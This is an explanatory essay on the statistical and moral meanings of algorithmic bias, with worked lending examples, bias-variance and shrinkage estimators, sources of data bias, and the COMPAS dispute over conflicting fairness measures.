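# Statistical and moral senses of algorithmic bias, and why one system can combine them

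## What does it mean to call an algorithm biased?

An algorithm is biased when its results systematically depart from some standard. The standard may be a fact, such as how many people in a town repay their loans, or a moral norm, such as not turning people away because of their race. An algorithm is a finite set of rules for carrying out a task, and those accused of bias mostly make predictions about people. Lenders use them to predict who will repay a debt, and many American courts use them to predict who will commit another crime.

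In statistics, a method of estimating is biased when its results tend to miss the true value in one direction, and the term implies no blame. In ordinary speech, calling a judge biased implies that the judge has done something wrong. People use both senses when arguing about algorithms, sometimes on opposite sides of the same argument. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, named after a chant by British students protesting grades an algorithm had given them, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) attributes some of the ill feeling in the field to this ambiguity and to a similar one in the word "algorithm".

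Stinson's main example is an argument on Twitter in June 2020. A tool that sharpens blurry photographs had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems, which find their own rules in data, are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that the same tool would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. People who share this view often add that an algorithm is only mathematics, and mathematics can't be prejudiced. Their critics usually use "algorithm" more broadly, to mean the software together with its data and the institution that acts on its output, so the two sides could argue for a long time without disagreeing about any particular fact.

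### A lender's model

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) uses lending as one of its two running examples to explain how such systems work. A bank begins with its records of past loans. Each record contains what the bank knew about the borrower at the time, such as income and credit history, and whether the borrower later repaid. That recorded outcome is the *label*. A learning procedure searches the records for the combination of facts that best predicts the label. The result is a *model*, a formula that takes in the facts about a new applicant and returns a number, such as a 0.85 probability of repayment. The bank still has to decide how to use that number. It might lend to everyone who scores above 0.80, or it might give the score to a loan officer who considers it along with other information.

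*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes how universities use data on former students to predict which new ones will succeed. Fazelpour and Danks use "algorithm" and "model" interchangeably because, they note, people who argue about a biased algorithm nearly always mean the model and not the learning procedure that produced it.

The *target population* is the group of people on whom the bank will use its model, here everyone who applies for a loan. The people in the bank's records are a narrower group. The bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so the applicants it refused have no label.

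An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. Suppose the bank has made 1,000 loans and borrowers repaid 870 of them. The rule "divide repaid loans by total loans" is an estimator, and 87 percent is its estimate. Training a model works the same way on a larger scale, with the learning procedure turning the records into an estimate of repayment for every kind of applicant. Mitchell and colleagues note in a footnote that bias, in statistics, is a property of an estimator. Strictly, then, "biased data" is shorthand for data that make an estimator biased.

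A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. If 345 of the bank's 375 home-owning borrowers repaid, and 525 of its 625 renting borrowers did, the base rates of repayment in the records are 92 percent for owners and 84 percent for renters. A model with data on who rents will tend to give renters lower scores. Few people would object to that in itself, but the same arithmetic applies when the groups are men and women, or Black and white applicants, and in those cases the law often restricts it. Discrimination law in fields such as employment, credit and housing lists certain "protected characteristics", and a group defined by one of them is a *protected group*. Mitchell and colleagues add that a trait can be sensitive even if no statute lists it, because of a particular history of oppression or because of what the model is for.

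### Bias as deviation, and bias as a fault

The bank's 87 percent repayment rate is accurate for its past borrowers. But suppose only 80 percent of all applicants would repay if the bank lent to them, because it has been turning away the riskier ones. Then 87 percent is seven percentage points too high as an estimate for the target population. Whether the rate is wrong, and by how much, depends on what we compare it with.

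In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use "bias" in what they call an older and more neutral sense, in which it "simply refers to deviation from a standard". An estimate that departs from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population, has a statistical bias. A judgment that departs from a moral norm has a moral bias, and legal, social and psychological biases are defined the same way. A deviation need not be bad under this definition. Fazelpour and Danks later added the word "systematic", so that a single unlucky error doesn't count. They also stress that bias depends on where and for what purpose the code is used, as well as on the code itself, so the same program for supporting students could be unbiased at one university and biased at another with different students or purposes.

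Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had defined the term quite differently two decades earlier in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), one of the founding papers of the subject. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) restates their definition, calling a technology biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups" to the advantage of others. To discriminate unfairly is to deny someone a good or an opportunity, or to impose something undesirable on them, for reasons that are "unreasonable or inappropriate". The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair, so a systematic error with no unfair outcome is not a bias in this sense, and neither is an unfair outcome that happens once by accident.

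Stinson describes two cases involving alphabetical order that show how much the definitions differ. In one, Stinson supervised an exam for a very large mathematics course, in the hall for students at the end of the alphabet. All but one of the roughly 80 students whose surnames began with Z were Asian. The make-up of that group differed sharply from that of the whole course, so by Danks and London's definition there was a bias relative to a statistical standard. But every hall had the same desks and lighting, and no student was disadvantaged, so by Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition there was no bias.

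In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used the same rule to assign pupils to online classes. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. (In United States census data, 6.8 percent of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of those who identify as white.) Only the stakes differed from the earlier case. A group of children missed two weeks of school because of a trait that tracks race, and Stinson argues that this case does meet Friedman and Nissenbaum's test.

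Friedman and her colleagues wrote that "bias" in its most general sense means "slant", but they used the word more narrowly because they were concerned with slants that do moral harm. The statistical and moral camps therefore disagree less about the world than about what to call bias, although philosophers still argue over whether a single concept underlies all the uses.

Most current writing leans towards the narrower use or switches between the two. Mitchell and colleagues call "bias" an overloaded word, and report that in the popular media it has come to mean that a model performs unjustifiably worse for disadvantaged groups. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes". This definition lists "unjust" alongside "inaccurate" as if they were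 degrees of the same defect. They often occur together, but a prediction can be accurate and still serve an unjust purpose, or be slightly inaccurate without wronging anyone.

The neutral definition has a drawback, which Birhane's entry also records. Some critics hold that "algorithmic bias" is already too abstract a name for what may be plain racism or misogyny, and that the abstraction makes harm look like an engineering accident. Removing all blame from the word can only make that worse. But if every bias is wrong by definition, we have no way to describe the biases that designers add for good reasons. The neutral definition is therefore more useful for comparing statistical and moral failings, provided that whoever uses it also says which deviations are wrong.

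### Two lopsided professions

Danks and London use two occupations to illustrate the difference between statistical and moral bias. When they wrote, women were 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. These shares had changed little by 2025, when they were 10.9 and 97.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The Bureau counted 76.0 million women among the 161.3 million people in work in 2024, or about 47 percent. Women's share of aerospace engineers is therefore some 36 percentage points below their share of all workers, and their share of speech pathologists is about 50 points above it.

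Danks and London call both gaps statistical biases relative to the population. This stretches the statistician's usage a little, since a workforce is not an estimate of anything, but the comparison has the same form and also depends on a chosen standard. Women held 19.3 percent of all architecture and engineering jobs in 2025, and their share in aerospace engineering is only about 8 points lower. The data can't determine whether to use this narrower comparison, which takes the general scarcity of women in engineering as given, or the wider one, which treats that scarcity as part of what needs explaining.

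Danks and London regard the gaps as evidence of wrongdoing, and people often use them as a stand-in for moral bias when it is hard to observe. The shortage of women in aerospace engineering may point to hidden structures that work against them, and the surplus of women in speech pathology may point to something that works against men. Danks and London think discrimination is more likely to explain a gap that disadvantages women, because workplaces have a history of discriminating against women and no comparable history of discriminating against men. Unfair obstacles to men in speech pathology remain possible. Settling either case requires a definite moral standard, such as equal shares or equal chances for the equally qualified, and facts beyond the head count, such as who applies and who gets turned down.

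Inferring the absence of moral bias from the absence of statistical bias is just as unsafe. A profession with exactly 47 percent women would show no statistical bias on this measure, but its employers might still pay the women less for the same work.

### A charge without a standard

Danks and London conclude that merely calling an algorithm biased is "uninformative". The accusation leaves out which norm the algorithm departs from and how far, where in the system the departure arises, and whether it should concern anyone, all things considered. "Uninformative" is perhaps slightly too strong, since in ordinary speech the accusation does convey that the speaker thinks something is unfair. But it isn't specific enough for a designer to fix the problem or for someone defending the algorithm to check the claim.

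The best-known dispute in the field is about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many American states and localities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. COMPAS was even-handed by the measure its makers relied on, since Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* presents the controversy as a disagreement about which of these measures to apply. Both findings could be correct. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no tool that makes mistakes can fully satisfy both measures, so COMPAS was bound to look biased by at least one of them.

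Danks and London suggest that an algorithm could be free of moral bias because it is statistically biased. They imagine an algorithm that will help decide who receives health care. If its developers train it on accurate records, it will reproduce current conditions, and its decisions will help preserve them. If those conditions are unjust, the developers might instead train it on data that show the population as it ought to be. Those data would deliberately misdescribe the real population, so the resulting model would have a statistical bias.

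When developers add bias to a system to make it less biased, the bias they add and the bias they remove are departures from different standards, one statistical and the other moral. This sounds like a contradiction only if the standards are left out. It is still puzzling how a system could treat people more justly by being wrong about them on purpose. Doctors who are wrong about their patients usually treat them worse, and a bank that misjudges its applicants will refuse some people who would have repaid.

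## When is an algorithm statistically biased?

A bank can misjudge its borrowers because it drew an unlucky sample, or because its method leans in one direction. Statisticians call only the lean a bias. To separate the lean from luck, imagine that the bank could draw a fresh sample of borrowers many times and apply the same estimator to each. The average of all those estimates is the estimator's *expected value*, and the bias is the expected value minus the true value:

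bias = E[T] − θ

Here θ (theta) is the true value, T is the estimate, and E[T] is the average of T over repeated samples. An unbiased estimator has a bias of zero, though any single estimate from it may be far off. The bank has only one sample, so it can't observe the bias directly. It has to reason from how the records came about, or wait until it learns the true value some other way.

### Bias and variance

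Being right on average isn't worth much if the individual estimates scatter widely. An estimator's *variance* is the average squared distance between its estimates and their own expected value. Its *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the estimates and the truth, which depends on both the scatter and the lean. If m is short for E[T], every error splits into two parts:

T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

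Squaring this gives (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)², which we then average over samples. The average of (T − m)² is the variance. The quantity (m − θ)² is the same in every sample and equals the bias squared. The term 2(T − m)(m − θ) averages to zero, because T is equal to m on average. That leaves:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true default rate among self-employed borrowers is 0.2, and the bank has records of only ten of them. The obvious estimator is the sample mean, the share of the ten who defaulted. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016, so its mean squared error is also 0.016. Now suppose a loan officer guessed beforehand that the rate was 0.3, and the bank uses the average of the sample mean and that guess. The new estimator has an expected value of 0.25, so its bias is 0.05. Halving the weight on the data divides the variance by four,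 to 0.004. The mean squared error is 0.0025 + 0.004 = 0.0065, less than half of what it was, even though the guess was wrong.

The half-and-half estimator loses its advantage if the guess is bad enough. With a guess of 0.6, its bias is 0.2 and its error rises to 0.044. More data also removes the advantage. If the officer guesses 0.3, the two estimators have equal error at 48 borrowers, and at 1,000 borrowers the half-and-half estimator has about 16 times the error of the sample mean.

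Predicting whether a particular person will default adds an error that no estimate of the rate can remove. Even a bank that knew the rate was exactly 0.2 would be off by 0.2 for each borrower who repays and by 0.8 for each who doesn't. Its average squared error would be 0.16. Statisticians call this *irreducible noise* and add it to the sum as a third term when the error is in a prediction. The totals in the example are then 0.176 for the sample mean and 0.1665 for the biased estimator, which is a proportionally much smaller difference. The noise is irreducible only given what the bank records. If the bank also knew who was about to lose their main client, it could predict better.

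### Accepting bias for accuracy

Pulling estimates towards a fixed or common value is called *shrinkage*. It can reduce expected error even when that value is a poor guess. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, for three or more averages estimated at once from normally distributed measurements, some biased estimators have a lower expected total squared error than the sample means, whatever the true averages are.

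Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give the simple version that Stein later published with Willard James. There are k unknown values, each with one measurement X whose variance is 1, and the statistician begins with any guess μ (mu) for each. The James-Stein estimate is:

μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(X − μ)

S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the guesses. If the measurements are close to the guesses, S is small and the pull towards the guesses is strong. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of k. The James-Stein estimator's expected total is always below k, and it falls to 2 when every guess is exactly right.

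Efron and Morris used the method to predict the batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. Using the early averages as predictions gave a total squared error of 17.56, on a scale that equalises the variances. Shrinking them towards the average of all 18 players reduced the total to 5.01 and improved 15 of the 18 predictions. The prediction for Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who had started at .400, did not improve. Shrinkage cut it to .290, and Clemente went on to hit .346. Stein's guarantee covers only the total error. With 18 quantities, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error for a single unusual one by about four and a half. Efron and Morris therefore also tested versions that limit how far any estimate can move. One of them put Clemente at .334 and had a lower total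 error for these players than full shrinkage.

The quantities can be unrelated. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers towards their common average still lowers the expected total error. They also point out that the direction of the bias depends on how the data are coded. Clemente's rate of hits, .400, shrinks down towards the average of about .265. If we record the rate of failures for Clemente alone, .600, that number also shrinks downwards, which raises the estimate of Clemente's ability. Shrinking lowers the expected total error under either coding, so the mathematics can't determine which way to bias the estimate of one player.

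*Ridge regression* applies the same idea to predictive models. Ordinary regression chooses the weights on a person's recorded facts that fit the records with the least squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ (lambda) times the sum of the squared weights, and so pulls the weights towards zero. An appendix to *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) works out a simple case in which each group has its own weight. For a group with n records, a true weight θ and noise of variance σ²:

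bias² = (λθ)² / (n + λ)²

variance = σ²n / (n + λ)²

The half-and-half estimator is a case of this, with n = 10, λ = 10 and all rates measured from 0.3 instead of zero. The same penalty would pull the estimate for a group of 1,000 borrowers only 1 percent of the way to 0.3, compared with halfway for the group of ten. A single penalty can therefore bias the estimates for a small group much more than those for a large one. Whether this favours the small group depends on whether its true rate is above or below 0.3.

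Ridge regression and the James-Stein estimator shrink estimates, such as those of batting averages, only to reduce error. Fairness penalties put a different term into the same kind of formula, and designers add them for moral reasons.

### Inductive bias

Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" in another technical sense, usually called *inductive bias*. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* defines the bias of a learning algorithm as every factor other than the training data that influences which rule it selects. Such a factor might be a preference for simple rules or a restriction on the kinds of rule the program can express. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program without any bias could not generalise beyond the examples it had seen. For example, records of borrowers aged 30, 40 and 50 fit many rules that disagree about a borrower of 35, so something besides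 the records has to select one.

An inductive bias may or may not produce a statistical one. Turney distinguishes the strength of an inductive bias (how few rules it leaves open) from its correctness (whether it allows the program to arrive at the true rule). A program that ignores the records and always answers 0.3 has the strongest possible inductive bias and zero variance. Its statistical bias is zero if the true default rate is 0.3, but 0.1 if the true rate is 0.2. All learning algorithms have an inductive bias, and people sometimes cite this to defend a model, but it has no bearing on whether the model's estimates are systematically wrong.

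### When the records do not match the world

In the baseball example, the records were sound and the statisticians added the bias themselves, but most complaints about biased algorithms concern the data. Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the sample used to train a model and the world as it currently is. Strictly, bias is a property of estimators, so they explain that unrepresentative data, measurement error or the wrong form of model can each bias the estimates of probabilities, or of the fairness measures that people compute from them.

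The two usages are compatible if θ is the true value in the target population and we average over samples drawn the way the bank actually draws them. The bank's 87 percent repayment rate, against a true 80 percent for all applicants, is then an example of both. Collecting more of the same records wouldn't remove the bias. With 1,000 loans the estimates typically vary by about one percentage point, and with a million they hardly vary, but they still centre on 87 percent.

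*Sampling bias* arises when the data do not represent everyone to whom the model will apply. Stinson describes Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app recorded more of their bumps. The resulting map of the city's bad roads would be wrong even if every report were accurate.

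The bank has no labels for the applicants it refused, a harder version of this problem that researchers call *selective labels*. It also occurs in pretrial release, where a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. A model for advising judges learns from defendants whom earlier judges released, since those in jail could not be rearrested. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases the 60 who seem most reliable in court, and 6 of them are rearrested. Of the 40 who stay in jail, 12 would have been rearrested if released. The true rearrest rate for people with this file is 18 percent, but the recorded rate is 10 percent.

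Modelling could in principle correct for this if, among people with the same file, release were unrelated to risk. Statisticians call that assumption *missing at random*, and it fails here because the judge noticed something that isn't in the file. Mitchell and colleagues also describe files so serious that no judge released anyone with one. The developer can either extrapolate from less serious files, although models often do badly on people unlike those in their training data, or trust the judges and assume that everyone they detained would have committed a crime. Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are convenient but unlikely to hold.

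*Measurement error* can bias a model even if its sample includes everyone. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records usually show who was arrested. If 10 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates will be 5 percent and 2.5 percent. A model trained on arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to offend. Epidemiologists call this *differential* measurement error, because its size varies by group. If the police caught the same share of offenders everywhere, the model would understate crime but still get the ratio between neighbourhoods right.

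The faulty record may also be one of the facts that go into the prediction. Mitchell and colleagues note that credit histories often count only loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, made more use of informal lending, so the histories leave out many debts that their members repaid. (Records can also be accurate and still reflect an injustice, which is what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias.)

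A mismatch can also appear when someone uses a model in a new place. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a town where nine out of ten borrowers rent. If owners and renters there repay at the same rates as in the bank's records (92 and 84 percent), the overall rate will be 84.8 percent. The old figure of 87 percent would then be biased, but a model that scores owners and renters separately would still be right. If the town's renters are mostly students with little income, the separate scores may be wrong too. Statisticians call any such change a *distribution shift*.

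### Why a model errs more for one group

A model may also make more mistakes about one group than another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used the bias-variance decomposition to ask where such gaps come from. Imagine training the same kind of model on many samples. For each person, the *main prediction* is the average of the models' answers, or the majority vote if the answer is yes or no. Bias is the error of the main prediction compared with the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded facts. Variance measures how far individual models stray from the main prediction, and noise is the error that even the best prediction leaves. If N, B and V stand for the average noise, bias and variance in groups 0 and 1, the gap in error between the groups is:

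|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

(For yes-or-no answers the averages carry weights, and some variance counts negatively, since a model that departs from a wrong majority is right.)

Each term in the formula has its own remedy. If the groups differ in bias, the model is probably too rigid to fit both, so the developer should try a more flexible one. If they differ in variance, more records may help, particularly from the group with fewer. If they differ in noise, the developer needs new kinds of facts about people. Chen and colleagues prove that without such facts, a model can close a gap in noise only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions. They thought most fairness methods of the time did this, often without any check on whether better data would have made it unnecessary.

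Chen and colleagues tested the idea on three data sets. One, known as Adult, contains 32,561 American census records, which a model uses to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45 percent of the women who earned that much and 39 percent of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this kind of gap by 40 percent. But the curves they fitted implied that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, and a gap of about 8 points in how often the model wrongly predicted a high income. Part of the problem seemed to be what the census recorded. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women but only 16 percent of high-earning men, and Chen and colleagues suggested that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

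In the second test, the model used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die there. Its error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, even though the two groups died at similar rates, 10.3 and 10.9 percent. White patients were 71 percent of the sample, but the model was not most accurate for them, so group size alone can't explain the gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. In the third test, the model predicted readers' ratings from the text of book reviews, with a squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Chen and colleagues estimated that adding reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate this gap.

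They concluded that collecting data often reduces such gaps without reducing accuracy. But their extra records came from the same source as the originals, and a hospital that has used all its own records must get more from other hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding another hospital's patients can make a model less accurate. The larger sample lowers the variance, but the new patients differ from those the model will serve. If a developer uses up a small, well-matched set of records and keeps adding from a large, poorly matched one, the mismatch can grow with every addition.

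Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested how adding data from another source affects particular groups, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added up to 1,000 from another. At one hospital, data from any of the others improved accuracy for white and Black patients and reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Choosing the source with the most patients from a group did not reliably help that group, and neither did choosing the source whose patients were most similar. Each test used only 400 patients, so some of this variation may be chance. The gap between a model's average prediction for a group and the group's actual rate was a better guide, as groups with a larger gap had lower accuracy. This gap is close to the original statistical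 notion of bias.

Other researchers have found that variance matters more than early work on fairness assumed. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that large image classifiers fit their training pictures almost perfectly, so their bias in this sense is near zero. The gaps between groups come almost entirely from how the models handle new pictures. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, retrained models many times on different subsamples of the same data. For nearly a quarter of the defendants in the COMPAS records, the retrained models split about evenly over whether the person would reoffend, so a court relying on any one model would in effect be leaving the prediction to chance. When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, most of the standard test data sets showed nearly equal error rates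 across groups, though the Adult census data was one of two exceptions. Researchers who train only a few models may therefore be mistaking random variation between models for unfairness.

An algorithm can also wrong people through high variance in its errors. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, gives the example of essay-grading software. Software that is biased against non-native speakers marks them down systematically, while software with high variance for them grades some accurately and others arbitrarily, and the group's average may look fine. Debelak's auditing method tests for both problems. It sorts people by a trait such as age, adds up the model's errors in that order, and checks whether the running total drifts further than chance would allow. It then repeats this with the squared errors to find changes in variance.

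All these calculations measure error against the recorded label, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same share of offenders, but the police catch half of them in one and a quarter in the other. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would have no bias, variance or noise by these measures, yet it would rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous as residents of the second.

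## When is an algorithm morally biased?

The developer of that model could blame the records, because arrests are a poor measure of crime. Mitchell and colleagues ask whether the data would be free of bias if the police could record every offence. The data would then be free of statistical bias but might still be morally biased, because crime rates reflect unjust social conditions and depend on which acts legislators have chosen to make criminal.

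Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem, societal bias, with a cartoon of three worlds: the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to data. Societal bias separates the first world from the second, and statistical bias separates the second from the third. Better sampling and measurement bring the data closer to the world as it is, but they can't make that world more just. Mitchell and colleagues think societal bias may have no technical solution.

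Tests of a model's fairness can miss societal bias if they cover only the people the model scores. For example, if the police target a racial minority for arrest, a pretrial model may score everyone who is arrested fairly and still pass on the unfairness of the arrests.

The cartoon leaves open what the world should be like, and people who call an algorithm morally biased have several different norms in mind.

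### Norms an algorithm can breach

Some norms restrict which facts a decision-maker may use, however well those facts predict. Credit reports in the United States drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar change to a pretrial tool, which now ignores a missed court date once enough time has passed. Old bankruptcies may still help predict default, so a lender that kept a secret list of them might make more accurate estimates than its competitors, but using the list would breach the norm.

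The best-known restrictions concern race and sex. Deleting these from the records isn't enough, because other facts carry much of the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of women's colleges. Researchers call such a stand-in a *proxy*, but philosophers disagree about what makes something a proxy. A proxy might be a fact that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with a protected trait. An American ZIP code would then not be a proxy for race in lending, since it also reflects wealth. But if the test is whether past injustice produced the correlation, a ZIP code probably is a proxy, because housing discrimination helped to segregate American neighbourhoods.

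Other norms concern who ends up better off. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees an algorithm predicts will add most to its profits. The algorithm passes over a Black woman because she is more likely to have children, and a Black man because he is more likely to have elderly relatives to care for. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, since it maximises profits as intended. Kasy thinks most definitions of fairness make the same mistake of counting unequal treatment as bias only when it departs from the decision-maker's own goal. Kasy would rather judge an algorithm by its effects on the welfare of the people it sorts, with extra weight for those who are worse off, so even a perfectly accurate algorithm could be at fault.

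An algorithm can also compound past injustice. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2024) argues that if an action would compound a prior injustice, that is a reason against it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* explains the idea with the case of a woman who has suffered domestic abuse. Abuse raises her statistical risk of dying, so a life insurer has a motive to charge her more. She would then be paying more because of what someone else did to her. Better data wouldn't help, because the higher price already reflects her risk accurately. Hellman's principle gives the insurer a reason not to charge the higher price, but other reasons could outweigh it.

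Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that such decisions wrong individuals by compounding what others did to them. Eidelson is more concerned with groups, arguing that when algorithms keep distributing opportunities along racial lines, they entrench a pattern that harms society, whatever caused it. The two views can therefore conflict. If a racial gap had an innocent origin, a bank would have no injustice to compound, but Eidelson could still object to widening the gap. The insurance case favours Hellman, since the higher price would seem unfair even if abuse were equally common in every social group. But Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that some of the principle's intuitive appeal comes from a different duty that resembles it.

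The norm that has caused the most argument concerns how an algorithm's mistakes fall on different groups.

### What COMPAS got wrong, and for whom

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind the accusation that COMPAS was biased. The counts cover 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a flag and checked whether the defendant was arrested again within two years.

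| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag | 28% | 48% |

*Predictive parity* requires a tool's *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome, to be the same for every group. COMPAS came close, with PPVs of 63 and 59 percent.

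*Equal error rates* requires a tool to have the same *false positive rate* (FPR) and *false negative rate* (FNR) in every group. The FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, and the FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. COMPAS failed on both, with a higher FPR for Black defendants and a higher FNR for white defendants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia at one point mistakenly describes the false positive rate as the share of *flagged* people whom the tool flagged wrongly, which is 1 − PPV. By that measure, COMPAS was wrong about 37 percent of the Black defendants it flagged and 41 percent of the white ones, so the disparity would be reversed.

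*Calibration within groups* applies to scores instead of flags. It requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given risk score who have the outcome equals that score. With calibrated scores, 70 percent of the Black defendants who score 0.7 will reoffend, as will 70 percent of the white defendants who do. COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so its defenders checked a weaker condition, that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that this was approximately true. Calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity. If most of the flagged people in one group scored just above the cut-off, and those in the other group scored higher, a smaller share of those flagged in the first group will reoffend.

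Chouldechova also tested whether other differences between the defendants explained the gap in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error affects the PPVs but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

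### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the conflict between the measures follows from one equation:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, and the other symbols are the rates defined above for the same group. We can derive the equation by counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

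Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60 percent of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who do not, so the FPR is about 0.17. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

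Reducing the first group's FPR to 0.17 without changing its PPV would make the tool miss 74 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 percent. Chouldechova estimated that a similar adjustment to COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70 percent. The alternative is to let the PPVs differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly. At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores.

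The two sides in the COMPAS dispute chose measures that reflect different moral norms. Equal error rates reflect the idea that people who behave alike should fare alike, while predictive parity reflects the idea that a flag should be equally good evidence about anyone. Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the equation can't determine which idea matters more.

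How much an error rate matters also depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Suppose each of them spends an extra 12 months in jail. With COMPAS's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants. If a flag instead brought drug treatment or help finding a job, the same gap in false positives would mean extra help for Black defendants, and few people would call that a bias against them.

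In its reply to the makers of COMPAS, ProPublica accepted that the scores might look fair to judges, the tool's main customers, but argued that they look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies. Kasy similarly argues that, in simple cases, a profit-seeking decision-maker would want to meet predictive parity anyway. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, adds that machine-learning models typically meet this kind of standard by default. Meeting it is therefore weak evidence that anyone designed the tool with defendants' interests in mind.

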